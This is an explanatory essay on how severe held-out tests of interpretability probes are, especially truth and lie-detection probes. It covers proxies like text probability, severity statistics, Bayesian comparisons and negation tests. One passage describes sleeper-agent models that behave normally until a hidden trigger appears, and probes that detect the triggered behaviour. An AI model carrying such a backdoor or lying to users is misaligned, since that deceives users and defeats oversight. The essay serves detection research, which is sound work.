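# How severe are held-out tests of interpretability probes, and who chooses the test data?

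## Probes, held-out tests and what a success is taken to show

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, called a concept, from a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes the text. The concept may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or more consequential, such as whether a statement is true or the model is lying. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 as a way to catalogue the linguistic information inside neural networks. Much of the recent interest comes from AI safety. Language models sometimes output a falsehood when they apparently have the right answer, and a probe that read truth or deception directly from the activations could detect these cases.

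Builders usually defend such a probe with a held-out test, reporting that it still works on examples they did not use to train or tune it. It is easy to read too much into this result, because truth is correlated with other properties, such as being likely text or being widely believed. A probe that tracks one of these properties (a proxy) can pass many tests of truth without tracking truth at all.

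### How a probe is built and scored

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled in the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", sometimes with the right country and sometimes with a wrong one, and labelled each sentence true or false. They then ran the sentences through LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers, producing a list of thousands of numbers for each token at each layer. A probe reads only one of these lists, so its builder has to choose which token and layer to use.

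Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which activations to read. They gave the model a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether the claim was true. They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, copied activations from that run into the Chicago run, one position at a time, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. One group of influential positions covered the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, so for the 13-billion-parameter model they read the activations at the full stop, in layer 15.

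Each sentence is now a list of numbers with a label. The simplest way to fit a probe is to average the lists for the true sentences, average the lists for the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The resulting direction, θ, points from the typical false sentence to the typical true one. The probe scores a new sentence by subtracting the overall mean from its activations, multiplying each entry by the matching entry of θ, and adding up the products. A logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

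Suppose activations had two entries, and true sentences averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2). Then θ is (2, −1) and, with equally many true and false sentences, the overall mean is (2, 1.5). A new sentence at (2.5, 1) differs from the mean by (0.5, −0.5), which gives a sum of 1.5 and a score of about 0.82, so the probe classifies it as true.

Logistic regression is the more common method. It searches for the weights and offset whose scores best match the training labels. *LUMOS* (2026) fits one such probe per layer, on the last token's activations, and keeps the layer that does best on a separate development set. Both methods yield linear probes, since the score depends on a weighted sum. Researchers choose linear probes deliberately, because such a simple classifier has little capacity to compute the answer itself.

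*LUMOS* compares its layers by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a common score for probes. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true sentences scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true sentence scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false sentences above true ones.

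Accuracy, by contrast, depends on a cut-off. The same probe gets three of the five sentences right with a cut-off of 0.5, and four with a cut-off of 0.3. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but less so for running one, since the user still has to choose a cut-off. On a new kind of text, the probe may still rank sentences correctly even though all its scores have shifted to one side of the old cut-off.

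### What a random split cannot tell apart

The simplest held-out test divides one dataset at random. When Marks and Tegmark tested a probe on the dataset it came from, they trained on 80 per cent of the sentences and tested on the other 20. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) uses the same split for its truth probes. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), the error measured on such a test is a good estimate of the error to expect on further draws from the same distribution, provided that the test examples played no part in building the classifier, are independent draws from that distribution, and are numerous enough. Theorems support this result, but it does not cover data from outside the distribution.

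If a proxy agrees with the concept on every sentence in the dataset, it also agrees on a random fifth held out for testing. A probe that reads only the proxy, but reads it perfectly, therefore gets the same score as one that reads the concept perfectly. Ten times as many sentences from the same source would narrow the error bars but still not distinguish the two probes.

Real proxies rarely match the concept in every case, but they can come close. One possible proxy for truth is the probability of the text, since a model assigns a higher probability to "Paris is in France" than to "Paris is in Japan". In the city sentences, truth correlated at r = .85 with the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigned to the sentence. For sentences of the form "The Spanish word 'X' means 'Y'", the correlation was .95.

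Marks and Tegmark built a control set of 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, to test a probe trained only to detect how probable a text is. Without any truth labels in its training, the probe still accurately separated true Spanish translations from false ones. It did worse than chance on some datasets where the more likely text tends to be false.

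Training a probe on cities and testing it on Spanish vocabulary introduces a distribution shift, meaning that the test data differ systematically from the training data. But this shift would do little to expose a probe that tracked text probability, because text probability correlates with truth in both datasets.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example from earlier work that shows how badly a same-distribution test can mislead. A cause X varies at random with variance E², where E is a number that describes the environment and can change. The target Y is X plus noise that also has variance E². A by-product Z is Y plus noise of variance 1.

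When E is 2 in training, predicting Y from its cause gives an average squared error of 4, and predicting Y from the by-product, with the best weight of 8/9, gives about 0.89. On a random split, the error from the cause would therefore be more than four times as large. If E then changes to 0.1 and both predictors stay the same, the error from the cause drops to 0.01, while the error from the by-product is still about 0.79. A larger sample from the first environment would not have corrected the ranking.

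Using test data that differ more from the training data does not by itself solve this problem. Yu and colleagues point out that no classifier can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so we may learn little about proxies from a probe's failure on very different text.

An older worry was that a probe might simply learn the task from its training labels. To test this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. They then compared accuracy on this control task with accuracy on real part-of-speech tagging. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, so the network's success was much weaker evidence about the activations.

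*Probing via Prompting* (2022) later complicated the comparison. It found that control-task accuracy fell sharply when the probe read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so the control measures the activations as well as the probe. Other researchers began to measure the length of the description a probe needs to extract a property, on the view that a well-encoded property needs a short one. Barez and colleagues also cover tests that intervene on the model. None of the controls on a probe's capacity addresses the proxy problem. A probe that reads text probability would still appear highly selective, because it is not memorising words.

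### Three claims that a success may support

The most modest conclusion from a held-out success is that a simple classifier can recover the labels from the activations. A random split is enough to support this. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman argues that the conclusion holds even if the probe relies on a proxy, because activations that track a correlate of truth still carry information about truth, if indirectly. That is correct, but his measure of information is defined relative to a distribution, so the activations no longer carry this information on data where the correlation fails.

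A builder may claim instead that the probe will work in a stated use, such as an alarm on a deployed system. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat generalizing from one test to other relevant data as a separate inference, which needs evidence that performance holds up across those data. Deciding to rely on a classifier requires further evidence, including evidence that its scores reflect what its users care about. For this claim, the probe can rely on a proxy as long as the proxy continues to accompany the concept wherever the probe will run.

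Barez and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) of "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a hidden trigger appears. MacDiarmid's team derived a direction from pairs of texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. This direction detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, which is impressive detection for those models whatever the direction represents.

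The strongest claim is that the model has a feature for the concept. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), such a feature is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby to drive appropriate behaviour. People easily make this claim on too little evidence. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that judges simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model is determining truth by its early to middle layers. The accuracy supports the claim that truth can be decoded from that layer. The conclusion also requires that the classifier tracks truth rather than something correlated with it, and that the model uses the information the classifier reads.

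Decoding information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. One check is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether behaviour changes, although Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour proves little, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal components feed a probe's score and which feed the model's output. Removing components that mattered only to the probe could collapse its score while rarely changing the output, though the size of the drop varied widely between settings. Removing components that mattered only to the output changed the output every time and hardly affected the probe's score.

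In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, two kinds of probe classified Spanish translations about equally well, but their directions had very different effects on the model's judgments. The probes were trained on city sentences, and their directions were added to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations while it judged false translations. On the scale used, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The difference-of-means direction reached .77 and the logistic-regression direction .13. A proxy for truth can also score well on this kind of test. The difference-of-means direction from the control set of likely and unlikely text, which contains no truth labels, reached .70.

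How much evidence a claim about a feature needs depends partly on whether one is a realist or an instrumentalist about features. A realist holds that a successful probe has found something the model represents, while an instrumentalist regards it as a pattern useful to the observer and asks only what it helps to predict or control. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defends realism with the "no miracles" argument, that a theory's success would be miraculous if the things it posits did not exist, but concedes that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, make a truth feature more plausible by showing how one could arise. In their one-layer toy model, true statements tended to occur near other true statements, and the network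 learned to separate true from false because this improved its predictions of later text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) still requires realists to give evidence that singles out one explanation among its rivals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the pragmatist alternative, which is close to instrumentalism, and warns that it can lead to claiming success on easy proxies. The dispute determines which rival explanations matter in testing. An instrumentalist with a fixed use in mind can ignore a proxy that always coincides with the concept in that use, but a realist has to consider properties such as "commonly believed" and "verifiable". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial sentences cannot separate these properties from truth.

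The number of held-out examples and the score don't show how severe a test was, which is what a reader most needs to know. Philosophers of science call a test severe if it would probably have gone worse had the claim been false. A severe test of a probe therefore needs new data that would probably expose a probe that follows a proxy. The person who built the probe often chooses the test data.

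## What makes a test severe, and how different the new data must be

A student gets a very high mark on a hard exam. If students who have not learned most of the material hardly ever get such a mark, it is good evidence that she has learned it. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, use this example to explain what makes a test severe. A claim passes a severe test when two conditions hold:

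- S-1: the data agree with the claim.
- S-2: if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with it less well.

S-1 is easy to meet. If a truth probe classifies 90 per cent of new sentences correctly, the result agrees with the claim that the probe follows truth, but it may agree equally well with the claim that the probe follows text probability. Whether the test was severe depends on S-2.

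Mayo and Spanos write severity as a function of three things, SEV(test, outcome, claim), so a test has no severity until someone names the claim. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives an example with water temperature. Someone takes 100 readings with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the standard error of their average is 10/√100 = 1 degree. The average comes out at 152. The severity of the claim that the true mean exceeds some value m is then

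SEV(mean > m) = P(average ≤ 152, if the mean is m)

For the same readings, this probability is 0.98 for the claim that the mean exceeds 150, 0.84 for the claim that it exceeds 151, and 0.16 for 153. The formula uses a mean of exactly m because, of all the values that would make the claim false, m is the hardest to tell apart from the claim. An average as high as 152 would be even rarer if the mean were lower.

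For Mayo and Spanos, a severity of 0.98 describes the whole test procedure and measures how well it has probed a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. They also distinguish severity from a good track record. An older defence of statistical tests holds that we should follow them because we will then rarely be wrong in the long run. Mayo considers good long-run performance necessary for severity but not sufficient. She notes that performance has become more important in machine learning, but still sees a separate need to ask what a result justifies concluding about a specific claim. A probe's held-out accuracy is a measure of this kind of performance.

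The word "severity" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations support a theory only if they are severe tests of it. He called a theory that survives such tests corroborated, but denied that corroboration justifies relying on the theory. Corroboration describes past performance, and we know only that the surviving theory may be true. Popper rejected induction, and calling severe testing a reliable method would mean accepting it. Mayo and Spanos do accept it, and treat a low probability of error as a reason to infer the claim.

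This disagreement matters to anyone who wants to run a lie detector next month because it passed a test today. Popper's account does not justify doing so. Mayo and Spanos's account justifies relying on the result only to rule out errors that the test would probably have revealed. A builder's good faith does not make a test severe either. Mayo argues that a sincere search for flaws can still be one that would have missed them, though some readers take Popper to have thought sincerity was enough.

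### Severity against a named proxy

Mayo and Spanos developed severity for statistical hypotheses and did not discuss probes, so the following calculation extends their account. Suppose the claim is that a probe follows a concept, but the probe perfectly follows a particular proxy instead. The concept and the proxy give different answers on a share d of the test items, called discriminating examples. The probe gets all of these wrong and all the others right, so its expected accuracy is 1 − d.

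A builder now reports that a probe got 180 of 200 new items right. Severity against the proxy is the chance that a proxy-following probe would have scored lower. If the items are independent draws, the number K of correct answers has a binomial distribution:

severity = P(K < 180), where K ~ Binomial(200, 1 − d)

| Share d of discriminating examples | Expected score of a probe that follows the proxy | Severity of a score of 180 | Severity if the probe also errs at random on 10% of items |
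|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190 | 0.001 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 180 | 0.44 | 0.999 |
| 0.20 | 160 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

At d = 0.05, a probe that follows the proxy would almost always score at least 90 per cent, so a score of 90 per cent is no evidence that the tested probe follows the concept rather than the proxy. At d = 0.20, a proxy-following probe would score that high only about once in 10,000 tests, so the same score is strong evidence against this proxy.

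At d = 0.05, adding items lowers severity if the probe keeps scoring 90 per cent. Severity falls from about 0.08 for 18 correct out of 20 to 0.001 for 180 out of 200, and is practically zero for 1,800 out of 2,000. A probe that follows the proxy is expected to score 95 per cent, and a larger sample makes it more certain that such a probe would do better than 90 per cent. Adding items raises severity only if the probe being tested scores above 95 per cent. For a probe that scores 98 per cent, severity is 0.72 with 50 items and 0.97 with 200.

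The last column of the table covers a probe that follows the proxy imperfectly. If it flips its answer at random on a share e of the items, its chance of being right on any one item is

(1 − d)(1 − e) + de

With d = 0.05 and e = 0.10 this is 0.86, so the expected score drops to 172 and the severity of a score of 180 rises to 0.94. To quote 0.94, the builder would first have to know that a proxy-following probe would be this noisy, and S-2 also has to hold if such a probe is not noisy at all. As with the temperature readings, the hardest false case sets the severity, so it remains 0.001.

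Random errors also make the total score a poor way to tell whether a probe follows the concept or the proxy. A probe that follows the proxy and errs at random on just under 6 per cent of items has an expected accuracy of 90 per cent, as does a probe that follows the concept and errs at random on 10 per cent. Adding more items to the test will not separate the two by total score.

However, they make their errors on different items. With d = 0.05, about 10 of the 200 items are discriminating examples. A probe that follows the concept with 10 per cent random error should get about nine of them right, whereas one that follows the proxy with the same error rate should get about one. The chance that a probe following the proxy gets at least nine right is about one in a hundred million. The builder can therefore run a very severe test within a dataset whose total score is almost worthless, but only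 by picking out these items and scoring them separately.

To find examples where truth and the proxy disagree, the builder needs to know what the proxy is and measure it. This is feasible for text probability, which the model supplies. Such examples are presumably rare in Marks and Tegmark's Spanish vocabulary sentences and the majority in any dataset where the likelier text tends to be false.

### Which differences between datasets matter

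New test data must differ from the training data in a way that separates the concept from a live rival, meaning another explanation of the earlier success that is still plausible. Data can differ in topic, language, length or style without containing any more discriminating examples, and d can be zero even when the numerical distance between the two datasets is large. A test set made up entirely of discriminating examples can look almost identical to the training data.

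Philosophers of science have reached a similar conclusion about experiments. When scientists get the same result by several different methods, they call it robust and take it more seriously. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach (2018) asks how the methods have to differ. His main case is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jostling in water. He ruled out currents and evaporation, and suspected that the motion was peculiar to the plant he was studying, whose grains are unusually large and cylindrical. So he tried pollen from other plants, and saw the same motion. The cause could still have been something in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, and they moved too. Later physicists changed the container, the liquid and the lighting. The motion persisted, and in 1913 Jean Perrin concluded that unseen movements within the fluid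 must be causing it.

On one older account of robustness, different methods are valuable because they are independent. If three methods each mislead us one time in five, independently of one another, all three will mislead us together with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Schupbach objects that the experiments on Brownian motion were nowhere near independent. Two of them might use the same liquid, suspension method and surroundings, any of which could have misled the observer in both. Yet Perrin was right to count them as different evidence.

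The same objection applies to a builder who lists five held-out datasets in which truth and text probability are correlated. Multiplying the five chances of being misled, as if the tests were independent, would greatly overstate the evidence.

Schupbach proposes that a new method adds relevant diversity when it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier methods could not. The favoured hypothesis has to explain well why the method gives the result, and the rival has to explain well why it would not. For example, Perrin's hypothesis predicts that powdered rock will move in water, whereas the hypothesis of a vital force predicts that it will not. The new experiment may differ from the earlier one only in its particles, because other differences hardly matter.

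Biologists using early electron microscopes saw a baglike structure in bacteria, known as the mesosome. They concluded that it was an artefact when they found that it appeared only with certain ways of preparing the sample. Similarly, if a probe works only on sentences from one template, its success may be an artefact of that template.

Schupbach also works out how much a successful new test raises the probability of the favoured hypothesis H. Let E stand for the earlier results and R for the new one. When H and its rival exclude each other,

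P(H | E and R) / P(H | E) ≈ (h + r + c) / (h + c′)

Here h is the prior probability of H multiplied by the probability of E given H. r and c are the same products for the rival and for all other explanations together, and c′ is c multiplied by the probability of R given those other explanations. The denominator has no term for the rival because R would be almost impossible if the rival were true.

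Suppose, with invented figures, that the prior probability is 0.40 that a probe follows truth, 0.40 that it follows text probability, and 0.20 that it follows something else. Assume that the first success is certain under all three hypotheses, and that the second is impossible if the probe follows text probability but certain otherwise. The ratio of the second success's probability under truth to its overall probability is then 1/0.6, so the probability that the probe follows truth rises from 0.40 to 0.67. The test adds little if the rival it eliminates was already improbable, even though it eliminates that rival completely. If text probability had started at 0.05 and truth at 0.75, truth would have risen only to 0.79.

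A probe might respond to both truth and text probability. Schupbach allows for rival explanations that could both be true, but they still compete if accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. If text probability already accounts for a probe's success on city sentences, that success is no reason to believe that the probe also responds to truth. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the different methods are theoretical models. Held-out tests are closer to Perrin's experiments, where the account is most convincing.

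### Rivals that nobody has named

A builder can calculate severity against text probability or any other proxy that someone has thought of. But S-2 concerns what would happen if the claim were false, and a claim about a probe can be false in ways nobody has imagined.

Roberts, in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, raises this difficulty for scientific theories. He reads Mayo as requiring that a passing result be improbable under every alternative to the claim. On this reading, Newton's theory of gravity never passed a severe test. For every test that Newton's theory passed, general relativity predicts the same result to within the precision of the time, so Newton's theory was very likely to pass even if general relativity is true. This holds even though no one had thought of general relativity when most of these tests took place.

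Roberts also gives a way to construct such a rival to any general theory, by adding a field whose effects are negligible in the region of space and time where people have tested the theory and large outside it. The altered theory passes every test so far but is very different elsewhere. Similarly, a probe may follow truth on every kind of text its builder has tried and follow something else on other kinds. So no finite collection of test sets can be a severe test of the unrestricted claim that a probe follows truth.

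Mayo responds by testing theories piece by piece. In the 1919 eclipse expeditions, astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight. They could severely test whether the bending exceeded the 0.87 arcseconds that Newtonian physics allowed. To show separately that the sun's gravity caused the bending, physicists had to refute a series of explanations that would have saved Newton's theory, many of which fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did. Mayo says that at any stage, scientists have severe evidence only for limited aspects of a theory.

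Roberts doubts that even the pieces can pass a severe test. The expedition compared photographs of stars near the sun with photographs taken months later. Suppose the claim is only that starlight grazing the sun bent by about 1.75 arcseconds, Einstein's figure, during that eclipse. To test it severely, the astronomers would have had to rule out every dust cloud or other lens-like object anywhere along the light's path. With few assumptions, they could test only how far those particular stars had appeared to shift on those particular plates, which is a much narrower claim than general relativity.

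Claims about probes form a similar ladder. We need hardly any assumptions to say that a probe separated the true sentences from the false ones in a given set of 200. To say that it will do the same for further sentences from the same source, we must assume that the 200 were a fair sample. To say that it does so by following truth rather than text probability, we need examples where the two differ and a sound measure of text probability. To say simply that it follows truth, we would have to assume that text probability is the only rival explanation.

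The piecemeal approach suits probes better than it suits gravity, because many users need only a claim from the middle of the ladder. Someone who wants an alarm for lying in one kind of deployed system can list the proxies likely to diverge from lying in that system and test the probe against each. Such a list is less useful to a feature realist, whose claim is false if the probe tracks even one proxy missing from it.

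Roberts suggests a solution that is also useful here: state severity relative to a set of explicit assumptions. A builder could report that a test was severe assuming that text probability and common belief are the only plausible alternatives to truth. Readers could then dispute that list. Roberts recognizes that anyone can pass a severe test of an outlandish claim by assuming away the alternatives. He therefore wants to give credit only to assumptions that make new measurements possible and that independent measurements could show to be wrong.

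A list of rivals can meet something like the second requirement. A builder who assumes that text probability and common belief are the only rivals can construct several sets of discriminating examples in different ways. If the probe follows truth, it should do well on all of them. If it does well on some and badly on others, either a rival is missing from the list or the probe is picking up something about how the builder wrote the sentences. Consistent results across the sets do not prove the list complete, but they do test the assumption, because the results could have differed.

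Eliminating one named rival explanation does not by itself make the unnamed ones less likely. In the invented figures above, eliminating text probability raised the probability that the probe follows truth from 0.40 to 0.67, but it also raised the probability of "everything else" from 0.20 to 0.33.

### Severity and sample size

Glymour raises a different objection in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, which compares how severity and power behave as the sample grows. Power is the probability that a test will detect a given departure from the hypothesis under test, and it depends on a cut-off that stays essentially fixed. As the sample grows, the results expected from that departure move further past the cut-off, and power approaches 1. Severity uses the observed result as its cut-off. When that departure is real, the cut-off moves with the expected results, so the two never separate.

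Glymour shows that severity is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size. If we accept claims whose severity exceeds 0.95, we will wrongly accept 5 per cent of the time, whether we have a hundred observations or a million. To drive this error to zero, we would have to raise the threshold towards 1 as the sample grows. The closer the rival is to the hypothesis under test, the faster the threshold has to rise, and no single schedule for raising it works for all rivals.

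In the middle row of the table, where d = 0.10, the proxy leads us to expect a score of exactly 90 per cent. At that score, the test's severity is 0.44 with 200 items, 0.48 with 2,000 and 0.49 with 20,000, so a larger test still leaves us undecided.

The objection has limited force for probes. Choosing a threshold of 0.95 means accepting an error rate of 5 per cent, and anyone who finds that too high can choose 0.999. If a probe does better than the proxy would, severity approaches 1 as more items are added at the same success rate. At d = 0.10, a score of 190 out of 200 already has a severity of 0.99. But a very large test set does not make up for a lax threshold, particularly when a laboratory is screening many probes. At a threshold of 0.95, about one in twenty of the probes that follow the proxy would pass.

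Large samples create another problem, which Mayo and Spanos discuss at length. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. In the temperature example, suppose 10,000 readings averaged 150.2 degrees. That average would still be two standard errors above 150, so the claim that the mean exceeds 150 would again have a severity of 0.98, but the claim that it exceeds 151 would have a severity near zero.

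Likewise, a probe that scores 90.5 per cent on 100,000 items at d = 0.10 is almost certainly not following the proxy alone. But the result supports only the claim that its accuracy is slightly above 90 per cent. The probe might follow the proxy on nearly every item and something unrelated on the rest. We would again have to look at the discriminating examples to find out how often its output agrees with the concept.

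### The Bayesian alternative

Many statisticians would not use severity at all. Bayesians instead compare two hypotheses by how probable each makes the observed data. The ratio of the two probabilities is the Bayes factor, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives the new odds. On a common scale that goes back to Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 30 and 100 is very strong evidence. In a 2025 paper, Mayo replies to Bayesians who want Bayes factors to replace significance tests and believe these factors can capture what was right in the idea of severity.

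Severity and the Bayes factor can disagree sharply about a probe. The score of 180 out of 200 at d = 0.05 had a severity of only 0.001. Yet the Bayes factor is about 62 in favour of the hypothesis that the probe follows the concept and errs at random on 10 per cent of items, over the hypothesis that it follows the proxy perfectly. We would expect a probe that follows the proxy perfectly to score about 190, so 180 is surprisingly low and does count against that exact hypothesis. But if we let the proxy-following probe err at random on just under 6 per cent of items, a score of 180 is equally likely under both hypotheses, and the Bayes factor falls to 1.

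Mayo identifies this as a general problem with comparing two hypotheses that do not exhaust the possibilities. In an example from her opponents, someone sees one white swan and compares "90 per cent of swans are white" with "all swans are black". The second hypothesis is now impossible, so the Bayes factor for the first is infinite. Yet one white swan is almost no evidence against the possibility that 30 or 60 per cent of swans are white.

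She concedes that the problem affects Bayes factor tests, not all Bayesian inference. A Bayesian can spread prior probability over every level of random error and over many proxies, and the misleading factor of 62 then disappears. Schupbach's argument is itself Bayesian and includes a term for all the explanations nobody has listed. When the test is good, the approaches agree anyway. For the probe that got nine of ten discriminating examples right, the Bayes factor in favour of the concept over the proxy is 9⁸, or about 43 million, assuming 10 per cent random error under both hypotheses.

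Priors also make it easier for a Bayesian to deal with rival hypotheses that nobody has named. Roberts imagines a physicist losing patience with someone who objects that an undiscovered field might behave differently in another galaxy. A Bayesian can give such ideas a low prior and move on, while a severe tester has to rule them out or assume they are false. For a probe, a low prior helps when the rival is as contrived as "truth in sentences shorter than 40 words, and otherwise the number of commas". It helps less when reasonable people disagree about the prior, as they do about whether language models represent truth at all.

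A related objection is that judging a test by its severity ignores base rates. Suppose only one probe in a hundred follows its concept, and a test passes all of these along with one in twenty of the others. Out of 10,000 probes, the test would pass 100 that follow their concept and 495 that don't. A probe that passes would therefore have only a 17 per cent chance of following its concept, even though the test catches 95 per cent of the failures.

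The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein have raised versions of this objection against Mayo. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, defends her, arguing that Howson misunderstood classical statistics and that Achinstein relies on largely undefended assumptions about what we care about when we evaluate a hypothesis. Someone deciding whether to install a probe surely does care about the 17 per cent. But no one knows the true base rate, because to count the probes that follow their concepts, we would first need tests that can identify them.

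The deepest disagreement is about selection. Suppose a drug trial finds no benefit, and the researcher then searches the data until some subgroup of patients appears to have done better on the drug. For a Bayesian who looks only at the Bayes factor, the evidence for a benefit in that subgroup is the same as if the researcher had named it in advance. For Mayo, the finding is poor evidence if such a search would very often turn up some subgroup even when the drug did nothing. Some Bayesians would assign the subgroup hypothesis a low prior, but she thinks this misses the problem, because even a plausible hypothesis is poorly tested by a search that had little chance of exposing an error.

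A builder can do the same with test sets. Suppose a probe follows a proxy and has a 5 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the builder reports only a test that the probe passed, the Bayes factor for that test is the same as if the builder had run no others, but the severity of the whole procedure is about 0.36 instead of 0.95. A Bayesian can fairly answer that the other 19 results are data too and belong in the calculation. Either way, a reader cannot judge the strength of the evidence from the published score without knowing how the builder chose that test.

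## Truth probes moved to new topics and to negated sentences

A model that predicts text would benefit from tracking whether what it has just read is true, because that affects what is likely to come next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to explain that people once believed this, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to move on to the other planets. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used this argument to motivate an early truth probe, which they tested on topics absent from its training data.

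They wrote sentences on five topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies) from tables of facts. True sentences used the value from the right row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and false ones used a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For a sixth topic, they asked ChatGPT for well-known scientific facts and their opposites, and dropped 48 whose labels an annotator questioned. The six topics had 6,084 sentences in total.

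Their probe was a small, nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, holding out each topic in turn. They reasoned that a probe that works on an unseen topic must extract what the model believes, because it cannot have learned how that topic's facts relate to each other. Average accuracy was 83 per cent with LLaMA-2-7b, ranging from 69 on chemical elements to 92 on cities, and 71 per cent with OPT-6.7b, an older model from Facebook.

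The same network scored only 54 per cent when given the activations of BERT, a much smaller language model, so the wording of the sentences probably didn't reveal the labels. Azaria and Mitchell also considered text probability as a rival explanation. In a short list of extra statements, OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", yet the probe scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62. Two statements on the list contained a negation, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and the probe gave both low scores, but a probe that treated any negation as a sign of falsehood would have done equally well on them.

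They ran a harder test on 245 statements that OPT had generated. The probe's best accuracy was 64 per cent, partly because it classified about 70 per cent of the statements as true when only about half were. When they used some of the statements to choose a new cut-off, the best accuracy on the rest rose to 71 per cent.

### Inserting "not"

Azaria and Mitchell posted their paper in April 2023. At the end of June, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that they had rebuilt the probe for a larger model, LLaMA-30b, and tested it on negated sentences. They read three of the model's last nine layers, added 10,000 sentences about capitals, and kept the best of ten training runs. On unseen topics, their probes were between 69 and 97 per cent accurate, although the highest figures are partly due to the overlap between capitals and cities.

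They then negated sentences from two of the topics, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained the first set of probes only on the original, mostly affirmative datasets, leaving out the topic under test. For the second set, they added the affirmative sentences of that topic and negated sentences from the other negated topic.

| Accuracy (%) | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
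|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 83 | 82 | 81 |
| Scientific facts, negated | 41 | 37 | 37 |
| The same, after training on negated company sentences | 53 | 57 | 60 |
| Companies, affirmative | 72 | 77 | 74 |
| Companies, negated | 56 | 46 | 43 |
| The same, after training on negated facts | 57 | 63 | 60 |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. Five of the six results without negated training data were worse than that. A badly placed cut-off cannot explain them, because at worst it would give every sentence the same label and get about half right. The probe that scored 37 per cent labelled false sentences as true more often than it did true sentences.

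Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth. The probes had learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly more general conditions.

Inserting "not" into a sentence can test a truth probe more severely than moving from cities to chemical elements, even though the change of topic is much larger by most measures of distance. In each of these topics, the true sentences tend to join things that belong together, such as hydrogen and the number 1, and the false ones join things that don't. Marks and Tegmark later called this property "close association". A probe that detected only association could pass on one affirmative topic after another. Inserting "not" reverses the truth of a sentence without changing the association between its parts, so every negated sentence helps distinguish a probe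 that detects truth from one that detects only association. The correlation between text probability and truth also reverses, from .85 in the city sentences to −.63 in their negations, because LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

The results do not fit a pure association probe either. If the layer-56 probe had ignored "not" altogether, its 82 per cent accuracy on affirmative facts would have become 18 per cent on the negated ones, but it scored 37 per cent. The first proxy Levinstein and Herrmann suggest is "true and contains no negation". A probe following it would call every negated sentence false and score about 50 per cent, which is near the results for companies but not for facts. So the test is strong evidence that these probes did not follow truth, but it doesn't identify the feature they did follow.

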